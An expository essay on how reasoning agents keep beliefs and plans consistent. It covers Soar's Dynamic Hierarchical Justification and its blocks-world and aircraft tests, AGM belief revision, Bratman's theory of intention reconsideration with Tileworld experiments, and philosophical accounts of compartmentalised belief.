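|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I can reach the footbridge without using the stairs | entailment | C | A, B |
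| 2 | My route is the lift and then the footbridge | assumption | A, D and 1 | A, B, C, D |
| 3 | I need four minutes to get there | assumption | 2 | A, B, C, D |
| 4 | I should wait near the front of the platform | assumption | E | A, B, C, D, E |
| 5 | I will need my umbrella on the footbridge | entailment | F | A, B, C, D, E |

Assertion 1 adds nothing to the support set at first because it is an entailment, which the truth maintenance system will withdraw anyway if the lift breaks down. But her route is an assumption and would persist. When she adds the route, the system finds A already in the set and adds D, then traces assertion 1 back to C and adds C too. Her four-minute estimate depends only on the route, so it needs no further tracing.

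If the rain stops, the truth maintenance system withdraws her conclusion about the umbrella, and the subtask continues because F is not in its support set. If the lift breaks down, the system deletes the whole subtask and any subtasks below it. A and B still hold, so she starts again, works out a route by the stairs and estimates the time again. She also has to work out again that she should wait near the front of the platform, although that conclusion didn't depend on the lift.

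Assumption Justification would have withdrawn the route and the estimate but kept her decision about where to wait. With a fixed support set of A and B, she would have kept all three assumptions and taken her suitcase to a broken lift. A hand-written rule would have prevented this if the designer had thought of lifts.

None of this would correct her mistake about platform 9. She has to remember the platform number after she turns away from the board, but Dynamic Hierarchical Justification generally doesn't let her keep that memory in a subtask. The memory would depend on her seeing the board, so the system would delete the subtask as soon as she looked away. Wray and Laird therefore put remembered facts at the top level. The system has no higher level to track, so these facts stay until a rule removes them.

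The traveller still needs a rule that a later announcement overrides the board, but only at the top level. When this rule replaces A, the system deletes every subtask that relied on the old platform number. The people who designed those subtasks do not need to know about announcements.

### Tests with blocks and aircraft

Wray and Laird tested the method by converting agents that other people had already built and tuned. Each original agent used a fixed support set, and its converted version used a dynamic one. They started with the same division into subtasks and changed an agent's knowledge only where it would otherwise have behaved incorrectly. This limited how much they could improve the converted agents in other ways.

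In the blocks world, each agent had to build the tower from each of the 981 starting arrangements of three blocks on a table nine blocks wide in which the tower was not already complete. Only the agent could move the blocks, so the new method had few inconsistencies to prevent. The test therefore mainly measured the method's overhead in a setting where it is of little use.

| Average per tower, except for rules | Fixed support set | Dynamic support set |
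|---|---|---|
| Rules in the agent's knowledge | 188 | 175 |
| Decisions | 87.1 | 141.1 |
| Rule firings | 720.3 | 855.6 |
| Processor time (milliseconds) | 413.1 | 391.6 |

A rule fires when its conditions match the situation and the program applies its result. A decision is roughly the selection of a subtask or the start of work on it. The converted agent made 62 per cent more decisions because it kept having to restart subtasks. For example, the original agent's rules for starting to stack blocks required an empty gripper. When the converted agent picked up a block, its gripper was no longer empty, so the system deleted the subtask and the agent had to select it again while holding the block.

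Wray and Laird removed 29 rules that the new method made unnecessary and added 16, mostly for choosing a subtask while holding a block. The original agent lacked the rules for this, so it could not solve any problem that started with it holding a block. The conversion exposed this weakness in the original design, but they had to correct it by hand.

Processor time fell by about 5 per cent, even though the agent made more decisions and fired more rules. Wray and Laird say Soar spent less time searching for matches because the new rules were more specific. They do not expect the same reduction in other tasks. At most, the result suggests that the method need not slow an agent down when there is little to fix.

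The aircraft test used a smaller version of TacAir-Soar in which the agents knew how to fly only a few missions. In ten minutes of simulated time, a lead aircraft and its wing took off, patrolled, intercepted one enemy and resumed their patrol. Wray and Laird ran the scenario 99 times with each kind of agent. Recording what happened slowed an agent down, so in each run they picked one of the two agents at random to do the recording and measured only the other's performance.

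| Average per run, except for rules | Lead, fixed | Lead, dynamic | Wing, fixed | Wing, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the agent's knowledge | 591 | 539 | 591 | 539 |
| Commands sent to the aircraft | 109.1 | 142.8 | 1,704 | 869 |
| Rule firings | 2,438 | 2,064 | 16,540 | 6,321 |
| Processor time (milliseconds) | 1,683 | 1,030 | 12,576 | 2,175 |

The wing's processor time fell by more than 80 per cent, but most of that improvement came from changing where the agents stored their motor commands. In the original agents, each subtask stored its own commands, such as "turn to heading 135", where other subtasks could not access them, so two subtasks sometimes sent the same command. The wing sent many duplicates because it has to adjust its position constantly when the lead turns.

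The new method required the designers to move the commands. An agent usually works out a new heading partly from its current one, and the current heading changes as soon as the aircraft starts to turn. If the command were an assumption in the turning subtask, the system would delete the subtask just after the turn began. Wray and Laird therefore stored the commands at the top level, where every subtask could access them, and the duplicates disappeared.

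A designer could probably have made this change without Dynamic Hierarchical Justification. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) describes a Soar agent as interacting with its environment only through the top level, so that was already a natural place for the commands. The lead's results are a better guide to the method itself, because the lead spends most of the mission waiting and sends few commands. Its rule firings fell by 15 per cent and its processor time by 39 per cent. It sent about 31 per cent more commands, because restarting a subtask sometimes produced a slightly different heading, such as 90.1 degrees instead of 90.2.

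The changes to the rules give more direct evidence that the method does what its designers intended. Wray and Laird deleted 44 rules that had kept assumptions consistent across levels, and did not have to replace any. The total number of rules fell by only 52, or about 9 per cent, and they had to add, delete or alter rules 235 times to achieve this. They argue that most of this effort came from converting an existing agent, and that someone building a new one would need fewer rules without the extra work. That is plausible, but they did not test it by building a new agent.

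Neither test counted irrational actions. The tests measured how much work the agents did and how many rules they needed, not how often the original agents acted on a stale assumption or how much harm this caused. The case for greater rationality rests mostly on the design, which ensures that no subtask continues once the facts behind its assumptions stop holding, and on the single trial in which block 3 moved and the converted agent handled the change.

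The converted aircraft agents were also slower to fire. The time between an enemy aircraft coming into range and the agent pressing the fire button averaged 0.268 seconds for the original agents and 0.945 seconds for the converted ones. The converted agents had to divide the launch into smaller subtasks, and they repeatedly restarted some of these as the aircraft moved. Wray and Laird interpret the extra time as more accurate aiming and report that no enemy escaped because of it.

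A delay of two thirds of a second could matter more in another task. Doyle points out that a computation's usefulness is distinct from the resources it uses, and can depend on when the answer arrives. An agent that saves processor time over a whole mission may still be worse off if it is late at a critical moment.

### What Soar does now

Soar adopted Dynamic Hierarchical Justification in version 8 and still uses it. *The Soar User's Manual*, by Laird, Congdon and colleagues (2023), calls the support set a Goal Dependency Set. The Soar (2024) release notes list version 9.6.3 as current.

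The Soar manual describes essentially the same procedure. When the agent adds a persistent assertion to a subtask, Soar records the higher-level facts that led to it in the dependency set. If one of those facts later changes, Soar deletes the subtask, and the agent starts it again if it is still needed. The manual's example is an exploration robot that decides to travel to a distant place partly because its power reserves are good. If the reserves then fail and the change doesn't reach the subtask in which the robot made that decision, the robot could keep acting as if it had full power.

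The manual also advises designers on where to put assertions that have to persist. A count in progress or a guess the agent is exploring should stay in the subtask, so that Soar can remove it when its grounds change. A memory of something the agent can no longer see should go at the top level. If a calculation takes too much computation to repeat, its result should go there too, since the designer has decided to keep it even if its grounds change.

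According to the Soar manual, most persistent assertions are likely to belong at the top level in many agents that act in changing environments. This is the one level where Soar does not track the grounds for assertions, so automatic withdrawal can't cover most of what such an agent remembers. Designers still have to write rules to keep those assertions up to date, but the rules are at least all in one place, so they don't have to anticipate the details of every subtask.

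### Why the smallest change can cost more

Logicians have a well-developed theory of how to restore consistency, and its method is quite different from deleting a whole subtask. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the theory, known as AGM after their initials, in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* calls it the dominant theory of belief revision. AGM represents an agent's beliefs as a logically closed set of sentences, meaning that the set contains every sentence that follows from it.

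Belief revision theory covers three ways of changing a set of beliefs. An agent can add a belief (expansion), remove one (contraction), or accept new information while removing whatever conflicts with it (revision). In *Belief Revision and Relevance*, Gärdenfors writes that the guiding idea is for an agent to give up as few of its old beliefs as possible, and that defining what counts as the smallest change is a central problem.

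If the traveller accepts the announcement, she can remove the conflict by giving up any one of her other three beliefs: that her train leaves from the old platform, that it is the 10.40, or that a train leaves from only one platform. She gives up one belief whichever she chooses, so she can't decide by counting how many she would lose.

AGM theory deals with this by ranking beliefs by their "epistemic entrenchment", which Wray and Laird describe as a measure of how useful a belief is within the set. The agent prefers to keep the more entrenched beliefs. The traveller relies on the rule about platforms whenever she takes a train, and she would have to replan her whole day if she were wrong about which train was hers. Her belief about the platform number matters for about ten minutes, so she should give that one up.

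This is a sensible answer, but an agent with limited resources may not be able to find it. Wassermann (1998), in *Resource Bounded Belief Revision*, notes that AGM theory assumes a perfect reasoner with infinite memory. Alechina, Jago and Logan observe in *Resource-bounded belief revision and contraction* that people have taken the theory's principles to describe idealised reasoners. Wray and Laird also cite a mathematical result from Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob that finding the smallest revision can be harder than deduction. An agent that already lacks time to work out what follows from its beliefs would then have to solve a harder problem whenever it learned it was wrong.

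AGM is a coherence theory, in which an agent decides which beliefs to keep by how well they fit together. In the alternative, the foundations approach, an agent keeps a belief only while the recorded reasons for it hold. Truth maintenance systems take this approach, and Dynamic Hierarchical Justification extends it to subtasks. Wray and Laird cite later work by Doyle to show that the two approaches can be reconciled, but the approaches place different demands on an agent's memory, since the foundations approach requires the agent to remember where its beliefs came from.

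The two can also give different results when an agent removes a belief and then restores it. Under AGM theory's recovery principle, the agent gets back all the beliefs it started with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes recovery as one of the most debated topics in the field, and notes that it fails in closely related models that use belief bases, which do not have to contain everything that follows from them. The traveller's subtask would not satisfy recovery either. If an engineer mends the lift a minute after it breaks, the traveller has to work out her old route again.

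Other researchers have tried to make revision easier by limiting how much of the belief set it involves. In *Local Change*, Wassermann and Hansson (1999) note that an agent may hold very many beliefs but uses only a small part of them at a time. They define a form of logical consequence that depends only on the relevant beliefs, and use it to build local versions of the operations for changing beliefs. The traveller could then revise her beliefs about platforms without checking them against her beliefs about Yorkshire.

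She would first have to find the relevant part. In a discussion published by Commonsense Reasoning, Wassermann said she would like to make this easier and suggested that recording links between beliefs in advance might help. Dynamic Hierarchical Justification has an advantage here because a designer has already divided the task into parts, and the agent keeps a separate memory for each. The system can use that division instead of working out what is relevant.

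It then deletes the whole part without looking for the smallest change within it. In AGM terms, Wray and Laird treat the assumptions in a subtask as about as entrenched as the subtask itself. This is sometimes wrong, as with the traveller's decision to wait near the front of the platform. But deleting the whole part can still take less computation, because the agent would have to keep detailed records every time it ran a subtask, even if nothing changed, whereas it has to repeat work only when the system has deleted something useful.

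Suppose detailed records add 40 milliseconds to each run of a subtask, and the system takes 100 milliseconds to rework assumptions it didn't need to delete. Over ten runs, the records add 400 milliseconds. If the lift breaks down in two of those runs, the rework takes 200 milliseconds, so deleting the whole subtask is faster. If something breaks down in six of them, the rework takes 600 milliseconds, so keeping the records is faster. These numbers are invented, but they show that the better policy depends on how often the context changes and how much good work is lost each time.

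How a designer divides the task affects the second of these. Wray and Laird argue that the assumptions in a well-designed subtask depend on mostly the same facts. When one of those facts changes, the agent would have to drop most of the assumptions anyway, so detailed records would save very little. The traveller's subtask is less well designed by this standard, because her route depends on the lift and her place on the platform depends on her seat. If a designer put these in separate subtasks, a broken lift would no longer affect where she plans to wait.

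Repeated work also helped Wray and Laird find faults, because if an agent kept restarting the same subtask, they knew where to look. With the older agents, an inconsistency often became apparent only when the agent did something irrational, and by then its source could be hard to trace.

### When withdrawal interrupts the agent

Automatic withdrawal can interrupt an agent partway through a subtask. The original aircraft agents had a subtask for pressing the fire button and then waiting a few seconds while the missile cleared the aircraft. An agent could start this subtask only if it had no missile in the air. In the converted agents, the system deleted the subtask as soon as the missile left, because that condition no longer held. The agent never finished waiting, so it never moved on to guiding the missile. Instead it kept pressing the button until it had fired all its missiles, without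 success.

Wray and Laird solved this by making the wait a separate subtask that depends on a newly launched missile being in the air. The agent then fired once, waited and guided the missile to its target. The original subtask had combined two actions that needed opposite conditions, and it had worked only because the old system let a subtask continue when the reasons for it no longer held.

Other parts of the original agents also relied on inconsistency. One rule cleared temporary calculations when a subtask was still running but its starting conditions no longer held. The new method deleted the subtask before this rule could fire, so the designers had to rearrange the calculations. Removing inconsistencies can therefore break an agent that uses them as signals.

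Some sequences of actions should continue even though the situation is changing. If something interrupts an aircraft that is about to launch a missile, it may have to steer into position again, and by then the opportunity may have passed. Wray and Laird suggest copying the facts that the subtask needs to the top level before the sequence starts, and having the subtask consult only these copies. Changes in the situation then cannot interrupt the sequence, but the agent is working from facts that may be out of date. The designer also has to decide in advance which sequences to protect this way, and write rules to delete the copies afterwards.

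Interrupting a task can also be dangerous. Wray and Laird use an example from Erann Gat's 1991 thesis on mobile robots, in which someone is cooking dinner when a child gets hurt. The cook has to take the child to hospital, but should turn off the stove first. If the cook worked like an agent with Dynamic Hierarchical Justification, the accident could immediately end the task of making dinner. The system would then delete every assertion in that subtask, including any reminder about the stove, but the burner would still be on.

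The cook can deal with this by keeping "the stove is on" at the top level, with a rule to turn it off before going out. This brings back some of the hand-written knowledge that the method was supposed to replace. A designer has to work out which tasks leave something unfinished in the world and what the agent should do about each. Wray and Laird acknowledge that interruptions raise serious theoretical questions about the method's usefulness. They report that these have not been a problem in several later agents, but this is based on their experience as developers, not a controlled test.

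An agent could also stop and think when the context changes. RETSINA, a system for building planning agents, monitors the facts its plans depend on. When one of these facts changes, the planner works out whether the plan is affected and whether to repair it. The cook could use such a pause to remember the stove. But thinking takes time, and Wray and Laird point out that repairing a plan can take as much computation as making a new one. They suggest that Dynamic Hierarchical Justification could trigger such deliberation instead of deleting the subtask immediately. The agent would then need a way to decide which changes are worth stopping for.

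## Plans, and when to reconsider them

A person who rethought the whole day whenever something changed would get very little done. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman argues that people avoid this by forming intentions in advance and mostly sticking to them. The traveller decided on Tuesday to take the 10.40 to Leeds on Thursday. She did not need to decide again on Wednesday, and on Thursday morning she only had to work out how to get to the station.

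### What an intention adds to beliefs and desires

Intentions about the future shape a person's thinking long before it is time to act. Bratman thinks a common view neglects these intentions. That view treats an intention as only a combination of a desire and a belief. For example, someone who raises an arm to signal for a cab wants a cab and believes that raising an arm will bring one.

The traveller can rationally want both to catch the 10.40 train and to have breakfast with her sister at half past ten, but she cannot rationally intend to do both. Once she intends to take the train, she treats the question of whether to go as settled and moves on to how to reach the station. A desire to take the train, however strong, would not settle whether to go.

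Bratman gives two reasons why people don't leave every decision until the moment of action. Deliberation takes time, and they may not have enough of it then. People also need to coordinate with each other and with their own later selves. Until the traveller has settled on a train, her colleague in Leeds can't arrange to meet her and she can't book a seat.

Some philosophers reply that an intention could do all this and still consist of beliefs and desires. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* (2024), cites David Velleman and Michael Ridge as defenders of this position. He argues that the dispute hardly matters to someone designing an artificial agent, who has reason to give intentions a role of their own even if they consist of beliefs and desires. It hardly matters for the traveller either, who can keep to a plan for too long on either view.

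Intentions can play this role only if they fit together. Bratman requires a person's plans to be consistent with each other and with her beliefs, which he calls strong consistency. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) say in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* roughly that it should be possible for her to carry out all her plans together in a world where her beliefs are true. She must also fill in the details in time. For example, if she plans to catch a train on Thursday morning, she must work out beforehand how to get to it.

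Plans usually leave details open, and whether two plans conflict can depend on which details are settled. In one of Bratman and colleagues' examples, an agent plans to spend all her cash at lunch and to buy a book. These plans conflict if she also intends to pay for the book in cash, but not if she hasn't decided how to pay, because she could use a credit card.

Rao and Georgeff, in *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions*, build a similar requirement into a formal model. In their model, an agent can intend only options that are among its goals, and its goals can include only options it believes are available. Their example is Phil, a member of the US House of Representatives, who could run for the House again, run for the Senate or retire. He believes he could retire but doesn't have retirement as a goal, so he compares only the other two options.

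### How plans limit what an agent considers

Bratman and colleagues turned this theory into a design for an artificial agent, later known as IRMA (Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture). The agent stores its beliefs, its desires, the plans it has adopted and a library of recipes for getting things done. If the traveller were built this way, her Thursday morning might go like this:

1. The means-end reasoner looks for ways to complete her existing plans. She has to get to the station, so it proposes a taxi and a bus.
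2. The opportunity analyser proposes options in response to changes in the world. Her sister rings to say that she is in town until noon, and it proposes breakfast.
3. The compatibility filter compares each option with her plans. The taxi and the bus pass, but breakfast at half past ten does not.
4. The filter override checks the same options against a list of conditions that justify reopening a plan. Breakfast meets none of them. If her sister had rung from a hospital, the override would have let a visit through.
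5. The deliberation process weighs the remaining options, and the winner becomes a new intention. She compares the taxi with the bus. In the hospital case she would compare the visit with the train, and might still choose the train.

The filter saves effort only if it takes much less computation than deliberation. A designer could have it compare only times and places, which a program can do quickly. Such a filter will make mistakes. Bratman and colleagues call it "leaky" if it lets through options that conflict with the agent's plans, and "clogged" if it blocks options that are compatible with them. A filter that rejected everything before 10.40 would be clogged, because it would block a phone call that the traveller could make from the taxi.

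### When it is worth thinking again

The override determines how readily the agent reconsiders. Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when an incompatible option makes it reconsider, and bold when it keeps to its plan anyway. They illustrate the possibilities with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment and has to fix a terminal with a faulty display. She assumes the picture tube has burnt out, so she plans to replace it and takes a new one with her.

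| What Rosie finds | Does she reconsider? | What deliberation does, or would, recommend | Does her choice pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contrast is turned off | yes | Turn it up, which is far cheaper | yes |
| The old tube is repairable | yes | Repair it, which is slightly better | no, deciding cost more than she gained |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | yes | Replace it as planned | no, she lost time for nothing |
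| There is a spare tube, worse than hers | no | Use her own | yes |
| There is a spare tube, slightly better than hers, and comparing them would be easy | no | Use the spare | no |
| There is a spare tube, slightly better than hers, but comparing them would displace important work | no | Use the spare | yes, deciding would have cost more than she gained |

In the last row, Rosie installs a tube she would have rejected if she'd thought about it. Bratman and colleagues accept that this is suboptimal in a way, but they don't consider it a flaw in an agent's design, because stopping to find the better tube would have left Rosie worse off overall.

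Rosie makes a real mistake in each row where her choice turns out to be the worse one, but even a good policy will produce some mistakes. Suppose that she reconsiders whenever she sees an alternative to replacing a tube, and that this takes five minutes each time. In 4 jobs out of 20, it saves her an hour. She spends 100 minutes thinking and saves 240, so the policy is good even though it wastes five minutes in each of the other 16 jobs. She could waste less time by reconsidering less often, but she would then risk missing one of the four.

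No designer could remove these mistakes altogether, because an override that takes little enough effort to be useful has to get some cases wrong. Bratman and colleagues imagine an agent that deliberates about an incompatible option only when doing so would lead to a worthwhile change. Whenever this agent began to deliberate, it could be sure that the new option was better, so it might as well adopt the option at once. Cariani likewise concludes that an override that predicted the result of deliberation perfectly would make deliberation unnecessary.

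### Bold and cautious agents in a changing world

How readily an agent should reconsider its plans depends on its surroundings, and researchers have studied this relationship in simulations. Many of these simulations use the Tileworld, which Pollack and Ringuette designed to test agents in a world that changes unpredictably (*Introducing the Tileworld*, 1990). In the original version, an agent moves around a grid and scores points by pushing tiles into holes, while new holes keep appearing.

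Cariani describes how Pollack and Ringuette's agent decides what to do. Its override compares only the points, and makes the agent reconsider if a new hole is worth more than its present target by some fixed margin. Deliberation can use a fuller estimate, which for a hole that needs one tile is:

likely value = points ÷ (distance from agent to hole + 2 × distance from hole to tile)

Suppose the agent is heading for a 60-point hole four steps away, with a tile three steps from the hole. The hole's likely value is 60 ÷ (4 + 6), or 6. A 90-point hole then appears ten steps away, with the nearest tile ten steps from it, so its likely value is 90 ÷ (10 + 20), or 3. With a margin of 20 points, the agent stops to compare the two holes and finds that the first is still better. With a margin of 40, it would have carried on without comparing them, but it would have done the same if the 90-point hole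 had appeared one step away with a tile beside it, where its likely value would be 30.

In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) tested simpler policies in a simplified Tileworld. Their agents had no override. A cautious agent reconsidered at every tick of the clock, a bold agent reconsidered only when it had finished its current plan, and others reconsidered after a set number of ticks. Cariani would prefer to call the bold agents "stubborn", since changing one's plans can also be bold. He reports that bold agents did best when the world changed slowly, because they wasted no time on deliberation, and cautious agents did best when it changed very fast.

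Schut and Wooldridge made a similar comparison in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (2001) and added an agent that chooses its policy as it goes along. Their agents moved on a grid 20 squares wide and only had to reach a hole to score ten points. Each trial lasted 15,000 time steps. They measured an agent's effectiveness as its score divided by the highest score it could have achieved.

They varied the world's dynamism, its speed relative to the agent, from 1 to 80. At 80, a hole that lasts for 240 to 960 of the world's steps lasts for only 3 to 12 of the agent's. They also varied the time an agent needed to make a plan, from zero to four steps.

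When planning took no time, the bold agent beat the cautious one up to a dynamism of about 28, and the cautious agent did better beyond that. It makes sense that a bold agent does worse in a fast world, where it keeps walking towards holes that have gone. Its lead in slower worlds is harder to explain, because replanning took the cautious agent no time. When planning took four steps, the cautious agent's performance fell most, because it replanned after every move and so spent four steps out of five standing still.

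The third agent, which Schut and Wooldridge call adaptive, uses a rule based on Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's idea that deliberation is an action with benefits and drawbacks. The agent estimates how many holes have appeared since it last deliberated, then divides its average distance from all the squares on the grid by that number. If its target is closer than the result, it keeps going. Otherwise it reconsiders. Suppose its target is six steps away and its average distance from the squares is ten. If it estimates that one new hole has appeared, the result is ten and it keeps going. If it estimates two, the result is five and it reconsiders.

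When planning took no time, the adaptive agent beat both of the others at every rate of change. When planning was slow, it was about as effective as the bold agent but made far fewer moves. Schut and Wooldridge conclude that it was still the better agent. That is true for a robot with a limited battery, but the experiments' score didn't penalise movement.

The adaptive agent also reconsidered more often when planning took longer, even though each new plan then delayed it longer. More holes appear while a slow planner is planning, so its information is older when it starts to move.

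The agent's designers told it how fast its world was changing, and the rate stayed fixed, so it still depended on them for the most important piece of information. Cariani, discussing a later version of this work, objects that the rule also leaves out how much each hole is worth and how close the new ones are. The holes in the 2001 experiments were all worth the same, so their value made no difference there, but it would in most other settings. He suggests a more general rule, that an agent should reconsider when it can tell with almost no effort that an incompatible option is valuable enough in some respect. A traveller who has planned to go by train might reconsider if a friend offers her a free lift, because she can see that the lift costs nothing without working out whether the drive would be better overall.

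### Keeping a plan one would not now adopt

In these experiments, a policy is evaluated by its total score, but a critic can accept the totals and still object to particular actions the policy produces. Bratman describes someone who has decided to go to the theatre instead of a piano concert. As he approaches the theatre, he learns that a string quartet is also playing that evening. Suppose he would choose the quartet if he stopped to think, but he goes to the play without doing so. He has acted on a plan he would no longer adopt, and it seems irrational to do something merely because one decided on it earlier.

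Donald Davidson's view of intention supports this objection. In a passage that Bratman quotes, Davidson compares an intention to an "interim report" about which action is desirable, given what the agent now knows. If the agent turns out to be wrong about the situation, there is in general no reason to act on the report. On this view, the theatregoer's plan gives no reason to act beyond the beliefs and desires that led to it, which now favour the quartet.

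Bratman replies that reconsidering a plan takes effort, especially when other plans depend on it. The theatregoer may have booked a table near the theatre and arranged to meet a friend there. If rearranging all this would only make his evening slightly better, he does better to keep his plan, even though he would have chosen the quartet if he were starting from scratch.

This does not help if the quartet would have been well worth the trouble. For these cases, Bratman relies on the fact that people rarely deliberate about whether to deliberate. They habitually notice some changes and overlook others, and he judges these habits by how well they can be expected to satisfy the person's rational desires in the long run. If the theatregoer's habits are good enough by this test, he was reasonable not to reconsider. If he was also reasonable to form the intention, it is reasonable for him to keep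 it and act on it.

The argument resembles rule utilitarianism, which judges actions by whether they follow rules that have good consequences, and it risks the criticism that the philosopher J. J. C. Smart called "rule-worship", which is following a rule even when one can see that breaking it would do more good. Bratman tries to avoid this by limiting his defence to people who have not deliberated about whether to reconsider. A theatregoer who has compared the two events and knows he would be better off at the quartet, even counting the trouble of rearranging, can't defend going to the play by citing his good habits. Bratman suspects that a designer of artificial agents could drop this limit, since the designer is choosing a policy for the agent as a whole.

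Davidson's supporter could agree that the habits are good and still say that the theatregoer went to the wrong event. One side is assessing his action and the other how he manages his plans, so their disagreement isn't about the facts.

### When the agent already has the evidence

The theatregoer's plan will at least get him to a play, but the traveller's plan to catch her train from platform 4 will fail, and she has already heard the announcement that shows this. Bratman treats plans like hers differently, holding that a person who comes to believe she cannot do what she intends must reconsider, whatever her habits.

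The traveller accepts that the 10.40 leaves from platform 9 and that her train is the 10.40, but she has not put the two together. If her duty to reconsider begins only when she draws the conclusion, she can escape it by not thinking. But her plan to catch the 10.40 from platform 4 breaches the requirement of consistency whether or not she notices, because it cannot succeed if everything she believes is true.

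Good habits might still excuse her for not noticing. It is sensible to ignore most announcements at a busy station, since nearly all of them are about other people's trains, but not one about the 10.40 to Leeds, when checking takes a few seconds and a mistake means missing the train. Suppose she usually picks up announcements like this, and missed the point of this one only because she was counting out coins. Then she has managed her plans reasonably, and Bratman's argument can clear her of carelessness. But it doesn't make her walk to platform 4 rational, because the walk still conflicts with what she knows.

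The leader of the air patrol, by contrast, can go on defending after an enemy aircraft flees, so whether it reconsiders its plan depends on its habits. Recounting after every flicker on the radar might take up the whole fight, but recounting whenever an enemy aircraft leaves would take little time. As Wray and Laird describe it, the leader has no policy for when to recount, because nothing connects the radar to its stored count. That is hard to defend as a reasonable habit of sticking to plans. Dynamic Hierarchical Justification would connect the radar to the count, and amounts to a cautious policy of reopening a subtask whenever a fact behind it changes.

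Bratman and colleagues' architecture does not yet supply that connection. It would help the traveller if she realised that platform 4 was wrong, because she would then drop that part of her plan and the means-end reasoner would look for another way to reach her train. But the filter and the override examine only options that another process has proposed. They do not compare new beliefs with existing plans, and Bratman and colleagues list this kind of monitoring among the remaining design problems. Making the override more sensitive would not help the traveller, because no process has proposed "go to platform 9" as an option.

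## Beliefs held in separate compartments

The traveller knows about platform 9 but walks to platform 4 because nothing prompts them to compare the two beliefs. The philosopher David Lewis described a similar lapse of his own in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982). He had once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east-west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees, so the first two beliefs put the street and the railway at least 50 degrees apart, which contradicts the third.

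Egan, in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, imagines how someone with these beliefs would behave.

| Situation | What Lewis does | Belief that guides him |
|---|---|---|
| On Nassau Street, someone asks him which way is north | Points across the street | The street runs east-west |
| On the train, someone asks him which way is north | Points along the track | The railway runs north-south |
| In either place, he wants to get to the other | Sets off at right angles | The street and the railway are parallel |

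Egan borrows Seth Yalcin's comparison of a person's beliefs to an atlas, from which the person uses one map at a time. On Nassau Street, Lewis uses a map that shows both the street and the railway running east-west. On the train, he uses one that shows both running north-south. Each map is consistent, and both maps show the street and the railway as parallel. Philosophers call these separate parts of a person's beliefs fragments or compartments.

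Suppose a friend with a compass calls Lewis to ask how to walk from the railway to Nassau Street. He might tell her to go north if he is on Nassau Street, or east if he is on the train. Each answer makes sense on the map he is using at the time, but at least one will send her the wrong way.

In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction. From "the railway runs north-south", Lewis could infer "the railway runs north-south or Princeton is in France". His other two beliefs imply that the railway does not run north-south, so he could then conclude that Princeton is in France. He never did, and his explanation was that something about how he stored or used his beliefs kept them "from appearing all at once".

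Egan argues that Lewis's behaviour doesn't fit the view that he has a single set of inconsistent beliefs that he uses all the time. It is hard to say how someone would act if he thought Princeton had an impossible layout, but he might choose directions at random or start reading about unusual geometries. Lewis does nothing like this. In one place he acts like someone with an ordinary picture of the town, and in another he acts like someone with a different ordinary picture.

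### Why people overlook what they know

Cherniak (1983), in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, explains such lapses by how people store and recall beliefs. Short-term memory contains what a person is thinking about now, and loses it within about half a minute without rehearsal. Nearly all beliefs are in long-term memory, where they have almost no effect. A person must recall two beliefs before comparing them, drawing a conclusion from them or acting on them.

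In his example, a man called Smith wants to know whether a petrol tank is empty. Smith knows that a flame can ignite petrol. He wouldn't touch the tip of the match in his hand, so he must also know that it is lit. He doesn't want to die, but he holds the match near the tank to look inside.

Cherniak suggests that Smith's memory works like a filing system. Smith needed more light, so he searched his beliefs about sources of light and recalled that a match would provide it. His belief that flames ignite petrol was in a different file, with his beliefs about lighting fires. Because he never had the two beliefs in mind together, he did not infer that he was in danger.

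Scientists make similar mistakes. At least ten years before Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, many microbiologists knew that moulds cause clear spots in bacterial cultures. They also knew that a clear spot means bacteria are not growing there, but they did not consider that moulds might release something that stops bacteria from growing. Cherniak thinks they had filed the first fact under practical tips about contamination and the second under theory.

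Unlike Lewis's beliefs about Princeton, Smith's are consistent. Compartments can therefore hide a useful conclusion as well as a contradiction.

Cherniak argues that Smith still believed the match could ignite petrol when he struck it. Suppose Smith lit a bonfire on Saturday, looked into the tank with a match on Sunday and lit another bonfire on Monday. If he did not believe on Sunday that matches start fires, he would have lost the belief and regained it without learning anything new. It is simpler to say that he believed it throughout and failed to recall it on Sunday.

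The psychologist W. J. McGuire proposed in 1960 that merely asking people to state related beliefs makes those beliefs more consistent. He called this the Socratic effect. On Cherniak's account, it happens because the questions bring the beliefs into short-term memory together. If someone had asked Smith what happens when a flame meets petrol, he would probably have blown out the match.

Cherniak argues that a memory as large as a person's must be divided into compartments. Searching all of it would take too long, and searching a random part would rarely turn up anything useful. People who search by subject usually find what they need quickly, but they miss some connections between subjects. Larger compartments would mean fewer missed connections but take longer to search. Cherniak concludes that "global rationality requires some local irrationality", though he does not claim that human memory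 is divided in the best way. Anyone with so many beliefs in separate compartments should expect a few to conflict, so he also thinks it reasonable for people to believe that some of their own beliefs are false. This claim is central to the preface paradox.

This defends Smith's memory in the same way that Bratman defended the theatregoer's habits. A good way of organizing memory can still lead to a bad action, and Smith's action was nearly fatal.

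Compartments can also limit the damage that a bad belief does. Egan argues that a person who is prone to forming beliefs unreliably may be better off keeping those beliefs apart from the rest, so that they affect fewer of his actions. He also imagines a student whose philosophy class convinces her that nothing causes anything. She might do well to let this belief guide what she says in the seminar but not how she plays billiards. But keeping beliefs apart also makes errors harder to notice. Lewis would have found his mistake if he had ever drawn a single map of Princeton with a compass rose on it.

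### Whether one person can hold contradictory beliefs

Davidson held that an observer has to find people largely consistent to see them as having beliefs. If he is right, contradictory beliefs are hard to ascribe. An observer who says that Lewis believes the railway runs north-south and also believes that it doesn't weakens her own grounds for ascribing either belief. According to Cherniak, W. V. Quine held that a correct interpretation of someone's words must not attribute any inconsistencies to them.

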